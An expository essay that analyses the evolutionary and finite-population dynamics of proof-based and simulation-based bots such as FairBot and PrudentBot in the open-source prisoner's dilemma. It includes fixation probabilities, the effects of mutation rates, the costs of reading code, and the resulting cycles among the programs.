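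In the continuous form of replicator dynamics, 1/f + 2 ln(f/c) stays constant, where f and c are the shares of FairBot and CooperateBot, so one can calculate the whole course of an invasion. Suppose FairBot starts at 10%, CooperateBot at 89% and DefectBot at 1%. DefectBot peaks at about 65%, by which time FairBot has grown to 20% and CooperateBot has fallen to 14%. DefectBot then declines towards zero, leaving about 91% FairBot and 9% CooperateBot. CooperateBot's share is then far below the level at which defectors could invade again.

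When FairBot and DefectBot each start at 1% of the population, DefectBot reaches nearly 99% before it declines. FairBot's share hardly changes until most of the CooperateBots are gone. After that, it grows among DefectBots as a clique does, slowly at first and then quickly.

In this model, then, defection is only temporary as long as some FairBots survive. The comment's conclusion holds only if they die out completely. That can't happen under replicator dynamics, but it can in a finite population. Among 100 players, a 1% share is a single program, which can easily vanish by chance.

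### How much time a finite population spends in defection

To see what happens when programs can disappear by chance, suppose there are 100 players, each of whom runs one program. At each step, two players are chosen at random and the first compares their average payoffs. The first player adopts the second's program with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference)),

where "difference" is the second player's payoff minus the first's, and β is the strength of selection. With β = 1, a player copies an equally successful program half the time and one that earns 2 more about 88% of the time. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, introduced this process under the name "pairwise comparison".

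A mutant's fixation probability depends on its advantage at every stage of its spread. Let Δⱼ be the mutant's payoff minus the resident's when there are j mutants. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive a general formula that, for this process, becomes

fixation probability = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(−β(Δ₁ + … + Δₖ))],

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. If all the differences are zero, every term in the sum is 1 and the result is 1/N.

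For FairBot among DefectBots, Δⱼ = 2(j − 1)/99, because each FairBot earns 2 from each of the other j − 1 FairBots and 0 from everyone else. The terms add up to about 8.84, so the fixation probability is 1/9.84, or about 0.10. A lone FairBot has no advantage at first, but it is about ten times as likely to take over as a neutral mutant.

For DefectBot among CooperateBots, the difference is 102/99 at every stage, and the fixation probability is about 0.64. CooperateBot and FairBot are neutral towards each other, so either replaces the other with probability 0.01. DefectBot replaces FairBot directly with probability below 10⁻⁴³.

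These probabilities use a player's average payoff per game, while Traulsen and colleagues use its total payoff from all games. Using the total makes selection 99 times as strong here and would raise FairBot's chance of replacing DefectBot to about 0.47.

If mutations are rare enough, each mutant either disappears or takes over before the next one arrives. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation processes with small mutations*, proved that such a population spends almost all its time with everyone using the same program. This makes it possible to calculate how long each program lasts before another replaces it.

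Suppose the resident program produces mutants of the other two kinds at equal rates, and let one unit of time be the average wait for a mutant of a given kind. A FairBot population lasts 100 units on average, because only one CooperateBot mutant in 100 takes over. The resulting CooperateBot population lasts about 1.5 units, and DefectBot replaces it in more than 98% of cases. The DefectBot population then lasts 9.8 units, until a FairBot mutant takes over.

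FairBot is therefore the resident for about 100 of every 111 units, or 90% of the time. DefectBot has 9% and CooperateBot 1%.

The calculation changes if some mutations are rarer than others. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) gives the general method, in which one resident replaces another at a rate equal to the rate at which the mutant appears multiplied by its fixation probability. If DefectBot produces FairBot mutants a tenth as often, each period of defection lasts ten times as long, and defection takes up about half the total time. The table gives the percentage of time each program is the resident.

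| Players | Mutations from DefectBot to FairBot | FairBot | DefectBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | as common as the others | 69.0 | 22.7 | 8.3 |
| 100 | as common as the others | 89.9 | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | as common as the others | 97.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10 times rarer | 50.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1,000 times rarer | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |

FairBot does better in larger populations because drift is weaker. With ten times as many players, a CooperateBot mutant is a tenth as likely to replace FairBot. The chance that FairBot replaces DefectBot also falls, but only to about a third of what it was.

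The calculation assumes that mutations are rare, and here they must be very rare because neutral drift is slow. When a CooperateBot mutant takes over a population of 100 FairBots, it needs about 19,800 comparisons on average, and new mutants must arrive much less often than once in that time for the calculation to be accurate. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) notes that the approximation often works beyond the strict rare-mutation limit. But more frequent mutation also introduces DefectBots earlier, and they interrupt the spread of CooperateBot.

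### What the argument has to assume about mutation

The comment's conclusion therefore requires FairBot to mutate into CooperateBot much more often than DefectBot mutates into FairBot. With 100 players and β = 1, defection becomes more common than FairBot if the ratio of these two rates is greater than about ten to one. For defection to take up 99% of the time, the ratio has to be about a thousand to one. Defection is permanent only if DefectBot never mutates into FairBot or any other program that can invade it.

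Random changes to a program's text might well be this unbalanced. A single edit can turn FairBot into an unconditional cooperator by making it cooperate when its search fails as well as when it succeeds. But a DefectBot that consists of one instruction would have to gain an entire proof search to become a FairBot. A large imbalance is less likely if defectors keep the search code. A program that still runs FairBot's search but defects whatever the result could become FairBot again through one edit. But the search no longer affects the program's payoffs, so further mutations would gradually damage it.

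The imbalance is also less likely if a mutation represents a person trying a program that others have already written. Someone in a population of defectors could then submit FairBot as easily as someone in a population of FairBots could submit CooperateBot, so the model with equal rates fits this case better.

Cliques change the long-run result more than the comment suggests, because a population can reach one even after it has fallen into defection. The commenter considered them only as a way of avoiding defection at the start. CliqueBot earns the same as FairBot in a population of DefectBots, so it also has about a 0.10 chance of taking over. If both kinds of mutant are equally common, half of all periods of defection end with a clique. CliqueBot can also take over directly from CooperateBot after drift has removed the FairBots. Its chance of doing so is about 0.65, since it earns 3 from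 each CooperateBot, as DefectBot does. If all kinds of mutant are equally common, about half of the populations that start with FairBots therefore reach a clique without a period of defection, and the average number of such periods is about 0.7. Once a clique has taken over a population of 100, it has practically no chance of giving way to FairBot, CooperateBot or DefectBot.

### A FairBot that simulates its opponent

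A program can also behave like FairBot by simulating its opponent instead of searching for proofs. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. The paper compares this program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

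When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every program in the chain has a probability ε of cooperating without simulating anything. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, and its average length is 1/ε programs, or 20 if ε = 0.05. The last program cooperates, and each earlier one copies the move of the program it simulated, so the two programs always cooperate with each other.

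Submitting the same program is also a best response. An opponent that cooperates with probability p earns 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p on average, which is highest at p = 1 when ε is below 2/3. An opponent that always defects earns 3ε, or 0.15 if ε = 0.05.

Simulation has a practical advantage over proof. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do, but one can still run it. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, showed that the simulating FairBot and the proof-based FairBot can cooperate with each other, whereas two different cliques could not.

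Unlike FairBot, the simulating program is slightly exploitable, because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. This creates a threshold that it must pass to spread among defectors. If it makes up a share q of the population and DefectBot makes up the rest, the average payoffs are:

- simulating FairBot: 2q − ε(1 − q)
- DefectBot: 3εq

The simulating FairBot earns more when

q > ε / (2 − 2ε).

The threshold falls from about 2.6% at ε = 0.05 to about 0.5% at ε = 0.01, so a smaller ε makes it easier for the program to spread. But it also makes the simulations longer, and at ε = 0.01 the average chain contains 100 programs.

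In a population of 100 with ε = 0.05, the simulating FairBot earns more than DefectBot only when there are at least four copies of it. A single mutant can still spread to four copies by chance. Its fixation probability under pairwise comparison is about 0.07, compared with 0.10 for the proof-based FairBot and 0.01 for a neutral mutant.

The simulating FairBot always cooperates with CooperateBot, so drift affects it as well. The AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) discusses how to avoid this. DefectBot can invade slightly earlier than before, once CooperateBot makes up about 65% of the population, because DefectBot also earns a little from the simulating FairBots. With 100 players and equal mutation rates, the simulating FairBot is the resident about 87% of the time, DefectBot 12% and CooperateBot 1%.

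More kinds of mutant can drift into a population of simulating FairBots than into one of DupocBots. For example, a program that always cooperates but has tangled code gets a payoff of 2 against the simulating FairBot, which only needs to run it, but DupocBot would defect against it.

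## Programs that also punish unconditional cooperators

CooperateBot can drift into a FairBot population because FairBot cooperates with it. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies but defects against CooperateBot. Selection therefore works against CooperateBot in any population that contains PrudentBots. But PrudentBots can disappear through drift while there are no CooperateBots, and they cooperate with some exploitable programs.

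### PrudentBot's two tests

PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X only if it finds both of these proofs:

- a proof in Peano arithmetic that X cooperates with PrudentBot
- a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that X defects against DefectBot

The cooperation test makes PrudentBot unexploitable, for the same reason that FairBot is. The DefectBot test picks out opponents that cooperate no matter what code they read. CooperateBot passes the cooperation test but fails the DefectBot test, so PrudentBot defects against it. Each entry below is the payoff to the program on the left.

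| | against PrudentBot | against FairBot | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| CooperateBot | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent can't cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot unless it checks how its opponent moves against some third program. Suppose an agent checks only how the opponent moves against it, and provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return, and CooperateBot provably cooperates with every program. The agent's checks give the same results for both opponents, so it has to cooperate with both.

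They also defend defecting against CooperateBot with a deliberately silly example. A cold virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost never does. With suitable payoffs, the virus is therefore a CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting friends.

### Why the DefectBot test needs a stronger system

FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove that this search fails, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. The proof is easy in a system that also assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic proves that DefectBot defects, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates.

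Barasz and colleagues therefore run the DefectBot test in PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot, too, defects against DefectBot because its proof search fails. If it ran both tests in Peano arithmetic, it couldn't confirm that its copies defect against DefectBot, and two PrudentBots would defect against each other.

With the stronger system, PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate for the following reasons:

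1. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. Peano arithmetic can check that proof, so it proves that FairBot passes the DefectBot test.
2. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot.
3. By FairBot's definition, FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot exactly when there is a proof that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot.
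4. This is the same circle as between two FairBots, and Löb's theorem again implies that both cooperate.

The same argument works for two PrudentBots. Using an even stronger system for the DefectBot test would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs. PrudentBot would remain unexploitable, because that depends only on the cooperation test.

### PrudentBot with a limit on proof length

Critch and colleagues asked whether a version of PrudentBot with a limit on proof length exists. Duclaux and colleagues constructed one that searches for both of the proofs PrudentBot requires, with the same length limit, k, for each. It defects against CooperateBot as intended, but its moves against DupocBot and copies of itself depend on an unsolved problem in logic.

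With a limit on proof length, PrudentBot can cooperate with DupocBot only if it proves within that limit that DupocBot's search fails against DefectBot. When a program's search fails, there may be no equally short proof of what the program then does. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Finding a proof would make the proved statement false, so the search must fail and the program defects. No proof of this defection can fit within the search's length limit, because the search would have found it.

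PrudentBot's behavior depends on how long a proof must be to show that no proof of up to n symbols leads to a contradiction. Such a proof needs at least nᵋ symbols for some ε above zero, but logicians don't know whether about n symbols can be enough. If PrudentBot can find the proof it needs within its limit, it cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copies. Otherwise, it defects against both. It then earns exactly what DefectBot does against CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and PrudentBot, and selection would remove it from a population of DupocBots.

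The calculations below use the idealised PrudentBot, which has no limit on proof length.

### How PrudentBot changes selection

Critch and colleagues suggested that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBot to survive. The payoffs support this. Let p, f, c and d be the shares of PrudentBot, FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. Their average payoffs are:

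- PrudentBot: 2p + 2f + 3c
- FairBot: 2p + 2f + 2c
- CooperateBot: 2f + 2c − p − d
- DefectBot: 3c

CooperateBot earns 3p + d less than FairBot, so its share of the population falls relative to FairBot's whenever there are any PrudentBots. PrudentBot earns c more than FairBot, so its share rises relative to FairBot's whenever there are any CooperateBots. PrudentBot benefits from punishing CooperateBot because it earns 3 by defecting and would earn only 2 by cooperating.

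The more CooperateBots there are, the more PrudentBot gains. Under continuous-time replicator dynamics, (1 + 2p)/f stays constant as long as there are no DefectBots, where p and f are the population shares of PrudentBot and FairBot. If a population starts with 1% PrudentBot, 39% FairBot and 60% CooperateBot, selection removes all the CooperateBots and leaves 35% PrudentBot and 65% FairBot.

PrudentBot also earns 2(p + f) more than DefectBot, because both earn 3 from each CooperateBot but only PrudentBot earns 2 from other conditional cooperators. In a population that started with 10% FairBot, 89% CooperateBot and 1% DefectBot, DefectBot's share rose to about 65% before it fell. If PrudentBot replaces FairBot, DefectBot's share never rises above about 2.4%.

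Even one PrudentBot makes it harder for CooperateBots to replace FairBots in a small population. Among 100 players, it lowers each CooperateBot's average payoff by about 0.03 relative to FairBot's. If the population always contained exactly one PrudentBot, a CooperateBot mutant would have about a 0.16% chance of replacing all the FairBots under pairwise comparison with β = 1, instead of about 1%.

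### How PrudentBot drifts away

When no CooperateBots are present, PrudentBot and FairBot earn the same from every program in the table. A single FairBot mutant therefore has a 1/N chance of replacing a population of N PrudentBots. CooperateBot can then drift in and let DefectBot invade, as in any FairBot population. PrudentBot adds a step to this indirect invasion but doesn't prevent it.

When CooperateBot mutants appear often, they keep giving PrudentBot an advantage over FairBot. During a long period without them, the share of PrudentBots changes only by chance, unless PrudentBot's extra proof search lowers its payoff, in which case selection works against it.

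The long-run effect can be calculated as it was for FairBot, with 100 players, β = 1 and rare mutations. The table gives the percentage of time each program is the resident, with and without PrudentBot among the possible mutants. In the middle and bottom pairs of rows, it is harder for DefectBot to mutate into FairBot or PrudentBot.

| Possible mutants | Mutations from DefectBot to FairBot or PrudentBot | PrudentBot | FairBot | DefectBot | CooperateBot |
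|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| without PrudentBot | as common as the others | – | 89.9 | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| with PrudentBot | as common as the others | 62.8 | 36.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| without PrudentBot | 10 times rarer | – | 50.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| with PrudentBot | 10 times rarer | 58.2 | 33.4 | 8.1 | 0.3 |
| without PrudentBot | 1,000 times rarer | – | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| with PrudentBot | 1,000 times rarer | 6.4 | 3.7 | 89.8 | 0.0 |

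When all mutations are equally common, PrudentBot reduces the time spent in defection to about a tenth. One reason is that a FairBot population is now as likely to be replaced by PrudentBot as by CooperateBot. Another is that a PrudentBot mutant has about a 65% chance of taking over a population of CooperateBots, slightly more than DefectBot's chance.

A population of PrudentBots lasts about 600 time units on average before it first falls into defection, compared with about 100 for a population of FairBots without PrudentBot. The time units are the ones used for FairBot.

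These figures assume that PrudentBot mutants are as common as other mutants. Deleting the DefectBot test from a program is probably easier than adding it. If mutations into PrudentBot are ten times rarer than all others, PrudentBot is the resident about 20% of the time and DefectBot about 6%.

### Exploitable programs that pass both tests

PrudentBot can't deter a program that cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, even if that program is exploitable in some other way. For example, a program might defect only if its opponent's text is exactly DefectBot's. This program earns 2 from PrudentBot and can spread by drift, but a DefectBot with one extra space in its code can exploit it.

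PrudentBot does no better here than FairBot did, because the payoffs among PrudentBot, this near-unconditional cooperator and the reworded DefectBot are the same as those among FairBot, CooperateBot and the original DefectBot. If these are the only mutants and all are equally common, the population again spends about 9% of the time defecting.

Barasz and colleagues describe a less obvious example, JustBot, also called JusticeBot. It cooperates with X if Peano arithmetic proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two programs make the same move against every opponent. But FairBot checks how X will treat FairBot itself, while JustBot checks how X treats a different program.

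A program can therefore exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot but defecting against JustBot. It has to tell the two apart by their source code, because they behave identically. Modal agents respond only to behaviour, so none of them can exploit JustBot. If JustBot cooperates with a modal agent, that agent cooperates with FairBot and so must also cooperate with JustBot.

PrudentBot is a modal agent, so it cooperates with JustBot as it does with FairBot. JustBot earns 2 from PrudentBot, FairBot and its own copies, so it can spread by drift through any mixture of them.

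Barasz and colleagues didn't expect JustBot to arise naturally, but copying errors could plausibly produce it. Suppose FairBot refers to itself through a stored record of its own text, as Howard's CliqueBot does. A copy with a stray space among its instructions would still store the original text, so it would look for proofs that its opponent cooperates with the original FairBot, as JustBot does.

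### Selective exploiters

A selective exploiter defects against an exploitable program but still cooperates with the residents. For example, a selective exploiter of JustBot can be FairBot with an added instruction to defect if the opponent's source code is JustBot's. Against any other opponent, it cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. The entries below are the payoffs to the program on the left.

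| | against FairBot or PrudentBot | against JustBot | against the selective exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot or PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| JustBot | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Selective exploiter | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose an exploitable program makes up a share x of the population, and the rest are FairBots and PrudentBots. A rare selective exploiter earns

2(1 − x) + 3x = 2 + x,

while the residents earn 2. It therefore profits however small x is. An indiscriminate defector that can exploit the same program earns only 3x, so it needs x to be above two-thirds. As long as any residents remain, the selective exploiter also earns more than the indiscriminate defector.

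When DefectBot replaces CooperateBot, the average payoff falls to 0, because DefectBots earn nothing from each other. The selective exploiter, however, earns 2 from its own copies. It could replace a population made up entirely of JustBots, and the average payoff would fall only from 2 to 1.5, when each program had half the population, before returning to 2.

Whether drift ends in collapse therefore depends on which programs can exploit the drifting program. If a selective exploiter appears early, it stops the drift and the population stays cooperative. The population collapses only if an indiscriminate defector can exploit the drifting program and no selective exploiter removes that program first. DefectBot can't exploit JustBot, because JustBot defects against it.

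PrudentBot selectively exploits CooperateBot, and it shares a weakness with other selective exploiters. Once the program they exploit is gone, they earn the same as the residents and can disappear through random drift. The exploiter of JustBot described here is FairBot with an added instruction, so it also cooperates with CooperateBot, and a population it takes over is open to CooperateBot again. A designer could avoid this by adding the instruction to PrudentBot instead.

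An exploiter might cooperate with the residents but not with its own copies. Barasz and colleagues describe a program that exploits JustBot and cooperates only with programs whose text is exactly FairBot's. In a mixed population of FairBots and JustBots, this exploiter also profits when rare. But its copies earn 0 from each other, so its numbers stop growing relative to FairBot's once there are half as many exploiters as JustBots. If JustBot has already replaced every FairBot, the exploiter can take over the population and bring the average payoff down to 0.

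That collapse would probably be brief. A FairBot mutant earns 2 from each of these exploiters as soon as it appears, because they cooperate when they read its source code. In a population of 100 with β = 1, the mutant has about an 86% chance of taking over.

### Why no test catches everything

A resident could add tests for more kinds of exploitable program, but an opponent can read the resident's code and behave well only in the tests. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* (2026) gives an example with simulation. A program cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. The opponent can run whatever program it faces with no source code to read. If that program still makes a move, it is ignoring its input, and the opponent copies the move. If it fails to run, the opponent defects. The opponent therefore cooperates with CooperateBot, passes the test and exploits the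 program that tested it.

The post concludes that opponents can recognise any test that uses a naive program, meaning one that ignores its opponent's code, and answer it differently from the real game. PrudentBot's DefectBot test is an example. An opponent that cheats on this test still can't exploit PrudentBot, which needs a proof that the opponent cooperates. But generous programs, such as the one that defects only against DefectBot's exact text, can avoid punishment by cheating.

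No set of tests is best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues illustrate this with TrollBot, which cooperates with an opponent if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against FairBot and PrudentBot. More generally, if two modal agents ever behave differently against a modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second, so having any particular test can lower a program's payoff.

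If there are enough TrollBots, CooperateBot earns more than PrudentBot. This happens when 2t > 3p + c + d, where t, p, c and d are the shares of TrollBots, PrudentBots, CooperateBots and DefectBots. But TrollBot is unlikely to become that common, because DefectBot does at least as well in any mixture of these programs and FairBots. Against CooperateBot, TrollBot earns 2 and DefectBot earns 3. Both earn 0 against DefectBot, FairBot, PrudentBot and TrollBot.

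Another limit is the strength of the proof system. PA+1 is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Barasz and colleagues define a program called WaitFairBot for each level K. It cooperates with X if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that X cooperates with WaitFairBot. PA+K can't prove its own consistency, so neither it nor any weaker system can prove that WaitFairBot cooperates with anyone.

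A comment on the forum post announcing the paper by Barasz and colleagues mentions WaitDefectBot, a companion program to WaitFairBot. For any modal agent, there is a level K high enough that the agent can't distinguish the two programs, even though it should cooperate with WaitFairBot and defect against WaitDefectBot. A stronger proof system only raises the level at which this happens. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot at high enough levels.

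Such failures prevent some possible cooperation, but they don't allow WaitFairBot to drift into a population of PrudentBots. At high levels, WaitFairBot and PrudentBot defect against each other and earn 0, so selection removes WaitFairBot when it is rare. JustBot is more dangerous because PrudentBot can prove that JustBot cooperates.

A program can receive cooperation even if it is hard to analyse in general. The same discussion describes a variant of FairBot that alternates between looking for proofs that its opponent cooperates and proofs that its opponent defects, up to a high limit. FairBot and PrudentBot can't predict all of the variant's behaviour, but both cooperate with it because it acts as soon as it finds a proof, which makes its move against them easy to predict.

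### Danielson's reciprocal cooperators

The idea of punishing unconditional cooperators is older than PrudentBot. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson built on David Gauthier's argument that it can be rational to accept moral constraints. Danielson let players communicate and also test and copy one another's principles, and he emphasised empirical tests of which principles succeed.

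Gauthier had defended a conditional cooperator, roughly comparable to FairBot. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator also requires its partners to treat cooperators and defectors differently, so it defects against unconditional cooperators.

Reciprocal cooperators exploited some of the more tolerant cooperators and so replaced them. PrudentBot similarly gains on FairBot by exploiting CooperateBots, although it tests how the opponent treats DefectBot. Testing how the opponent responds to the reciprocal cooperator itself could, in principle, also detect the program that defects only against DefectBot's exact text.

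The economists Sethi and Somanathan had shown that many reciprocal preferences can survive selection, but conjectured that fewer would survive competition with each other. Danielson (2002) later tested this in *Competition among cooperators*, using evolutionary simulations of several games. In the simulations, reciprocity was necessary but not sufficient for the best level of cooperation.

In some simulations, players raced towards what Danielson called the "moral high ground", and in others their preferences cycled unstably. When players used reciprocal mechanisms, hierarchies formed in which some cooperators exploited others. Unlike program games, Danielson's models concern preferences in a variety of games, but these hierarchies resemble the behaviour of selective exploiters. They also suggest that such exploitation may last instead of soon giving way to full cooperation. Danielson expected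 interactions that evolve around reciprocity to be complex, less than optimal and resistant to change.

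## When reading the opponent's code has a cost

Most models of program games, including that of Duclaux and colleagues, don't reduce a program's payoff for reading the opponent's code. If proof search lowers FairBot's payoff, CooperateBot scores higher than FairBot instead of tying with it, so it spreads by selection instead of drift.

Even a small cost helps CooperateBot spread among FairBots. Suppose reading code lowers FairBot's payoff by 0.03 per game and baseline fitness is 1. With no other programs present, CooperateBot grows from 1% of a FairBot population to two-thirds in about 530 generations. Among 100 players under pairwise comparison with β = 1, the cost raises a CooperateBot mutant's chance of taking over from 1% to 3.1%. In larger populations this chance stays near 3%, whereas a neutral mutant's chance keeps falling.

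In June 2018, a contributor to the forum LessWrong found that cooperation need not break down completely when reading the opponent's code has a cost. The cost allows CooperateBots to enter the population, but PrudentBot can survive by exploiting them.

### A price for each level of proof

The contributor subtracted ε from each program's payoff for every level of proof in its definition. CooperateBot and DefectBot lose nothing, FairBot loses ε, and PrudentBot loses 2ε because its DefectBot test involves a proof about proofs. The payoffs before these deductions were T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.

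Two FairBots are then no longer a program equilibrium, because the best reply to FairBot is CooperateBot. The best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot, and the best reply to PrudentBot is FairBot. Only DefectBot is a best reply to itself, so if each player must choose a single one of these four programs, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The contributor suspected that the same holds for all modal agents but did not prove it.

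Players can also choose their programs at random. For small ε, this adds two equilibria in which both players use the same probabilities:

- DefectBot with probability 1 − ε and FairBot with probability ε. Each player earns 1 on average, as under full defection.
- CooperateBot with probability ε, PrudentBot with probability ε/2 and FairBot otherwise. Each player earns 2 − ε, exactly what two FairBots would earn.

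No other modal agent does better against the cooperative mixture. PrudentBot already makes the best possible move against all three programs, so a better agent would have to make the same moves with a smaller penalty for reading its opponent's code. The contributor proved that a program with only one level of proof can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

CooperateBots avoid the payoff loss from punishing defectors, and FairBots avoid the additional loss from punishing CooperateBots. PrudentBots make up for that additional loss by exploiting CooperateBots, so this free-riding doesn't create an endless demand for programs that punish non-punishers.

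A reader of the post found another equilibrium, which mixes all four programs when ε is between 1/4 and 1/3. Each player gets 1 + 2ε, less than in the cooperative mixture, and the reader expected this equilibrium to be unstable.

### Where three programs earn the same

The same balance exists for other payoffs and costs. Let FairBot pay f per game and PrudentBot pay g, with g greater than f. Let c, p and d be the population shares of CooperateBot, PrudentBot and DefectBot, with FairBot making up the rest. For T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, the average payoffs are:

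- CooperateBot: 2 − 3p − 3d
- FairBot: 2 − 2d − f
- PrudentBot: 2 + c − 2d − g
- DefectBot: 3c

Without DefectBots, CooperateBot and FairBot earn the same when 3p = f. In general, this happens when

p = f/(R − S),

because a CooperateBot loses R − S whenever it meets a PrudentBot instead of a program that cooperates with it. FairBot and PrudentBot earn the same when

c = (g − f)/(T − R),

because PrudentBot gains T − R from each CooperateBot it exploits.

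With f = 0.03 and g = 0.06, the equilibrium population is 1% PrudentBot, 3% CooperateBot and 96% FairBot. Every program earns 1.97. A rare DefectBot would earn only 0.09, so it can't spread.

Everyone earns R − f at this point, so a lower cost of reading would help all three programs, but a lower cost doesn't help in every game. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), where only one player can accurately simulate the other, at a cost, the cost that gives the best joint outcome varies from game to game, and simulation can even harm both players.

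### Why the population moves away from the balance

The three programs beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. CooperateBot gains on FairBot because it loses no payoff to reading code, and PrudentBot gains on CooperateBot by exploiting it. Once few CooperateBots remain, FairBot gains on PrudentBot because it loses less payoff to reading.

Under continuous replicator dynamics, a small disturbance of the balance grows at the rate

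½ × c\* × p\* × (2R − T − S),

where c\* and p\* are the shares of CooperateBot and PrudentBot at the balance point. The disturbance shrinks only if T + S > 2R. This is the same as T − R > R − S, which means that PrudentBot gains more from exploiting a CooperateBot than the CooperateBot loses. Mobilia (2009), in *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations*, describes the corresponding rule for a symmetrical game: the shares spiral inwards if winners gain more than losers lose, and outwards if they gain less.

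The usual payoffs violate this condition. Studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma normally assume 2R > T + S, so that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other. With the payoffs here, PrudentBot gains 1 and CooperateBot loses 3. The swings widen by about 7% per cycle at first. Once they are large, each cycle lasts about three times as long as the one before, and the population is almost all FairBots about 94% of the time.

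The contributor's simulations showed the same pattern. From almost all starting mixtures of the four programs, the population went through a large cycle in which it was nearly all FairBots most of the time. A few CooperateBots would slowly increase, PrudentBots would exploit them, and FairBots would then replace the PrudentBots. DefectBots fell to a very small share. The lower the cost, the fewer starting mixtures led to defection.

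In another simulation, new players joined one at a time and permanently adopted whichever program earned the most against the existing population. No newcomer chose DefectBot unless FairBots and PrudentBots were very scarce at the start.

### When DefectBot can get in

Each large swing brings the population close to all CooperateBots. A rare DefectBot then earns 3 while the residents earn 2, so it can invade. But PrudentBot earns 2.94 there, and the two programs compete for the same victims. PrudentBot gains on DefectBot whenever

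(R − P) × (share of FairBots and PrudentBots) > g,

which here means that these two programs together make up more than 3% of the population. They don't need to be that common from the start, because PrudentBots multiply during the invasion. If nearly all the population is CooperateBot and 1% is DefectBot, an initial PrudentBot share of about 0.04% is enough to prevent lasting defection.

In an infinite population without new mutants, DefectBot's share shrinks from one cycle to the next. It grows during the brief periods when CooperateBots are common but shrinks far more during the long periods when FairBots dominate. This explains why the contributor saw so few defectors.

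In a finite population, PrudentBots may eventually die out, because fewer of them survive until the next rise of CooperateBots as the swings widen. Among 100 players, even the balance point has only one PrudentBot and three CooperateBots, so chance can easily remove either program. Once PrudentBots are gone, a DefectBot mutant that appears among CooperateBots will probably take over.

### A barrier around defection

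A cost also makes defection harder to leave. If FairBots make up a share q of a population of DefectBots, each FairBot earns 2q − f and each DefectBot earns 0. FairBot therefore spreads only if

q(R − P) > f.

With f = 0.03, FairBots need to exceed 1.5% of the population, and PrudentBots on their own need to exceed 3%. Without a cost, neither has a threshold.

A reading cost can make a temporary collapse of cooperation permanent. When reading is free, a population that starts with 1% FairBot, 1% DefectBot and 98% CooperateBot eventually returns to cooperation. With a cost of 0.03, FairBot's share falls throughout the collapse and never recovers. If FairBot starts at 10%, it recovers even with this cost.

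*Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) analyses the same game under other names. In its infinitely repeated game, tit for tat has a cost for its complexity and gets the same payoffs as FairBot against unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and itself. Without mutation, defection takes over in the long run at every positive cost the paper considers. The model has no counterpart to PrudentBot.

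van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and Out of Equilibrium II*, allowed a much larger set of strategies for repeated games and charged for each internal state that a strategy uses. They proved that, at any positive cost, the simplest version of "always defect" resists every mutant below some fixed share of the population. In their simulations, cooperation became more common as the cost fell and less common as the population grew.

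The same happens in the program game. The table shows the percentage of time that DefectBot is the resident, again assuming rare, equally common mutations, β = 1, and costs of 0.03 for FairBot and 0.06 for PrudentBot.

| Players | Without PrudentBot, free reading | Without PrudentBot, costly reading | With PrudentBot, free reading | With PrudentBot, costly reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.7 | 25.7 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
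| 1,000 | 2.8 | 60.5 | 0.3 | 25.7 |
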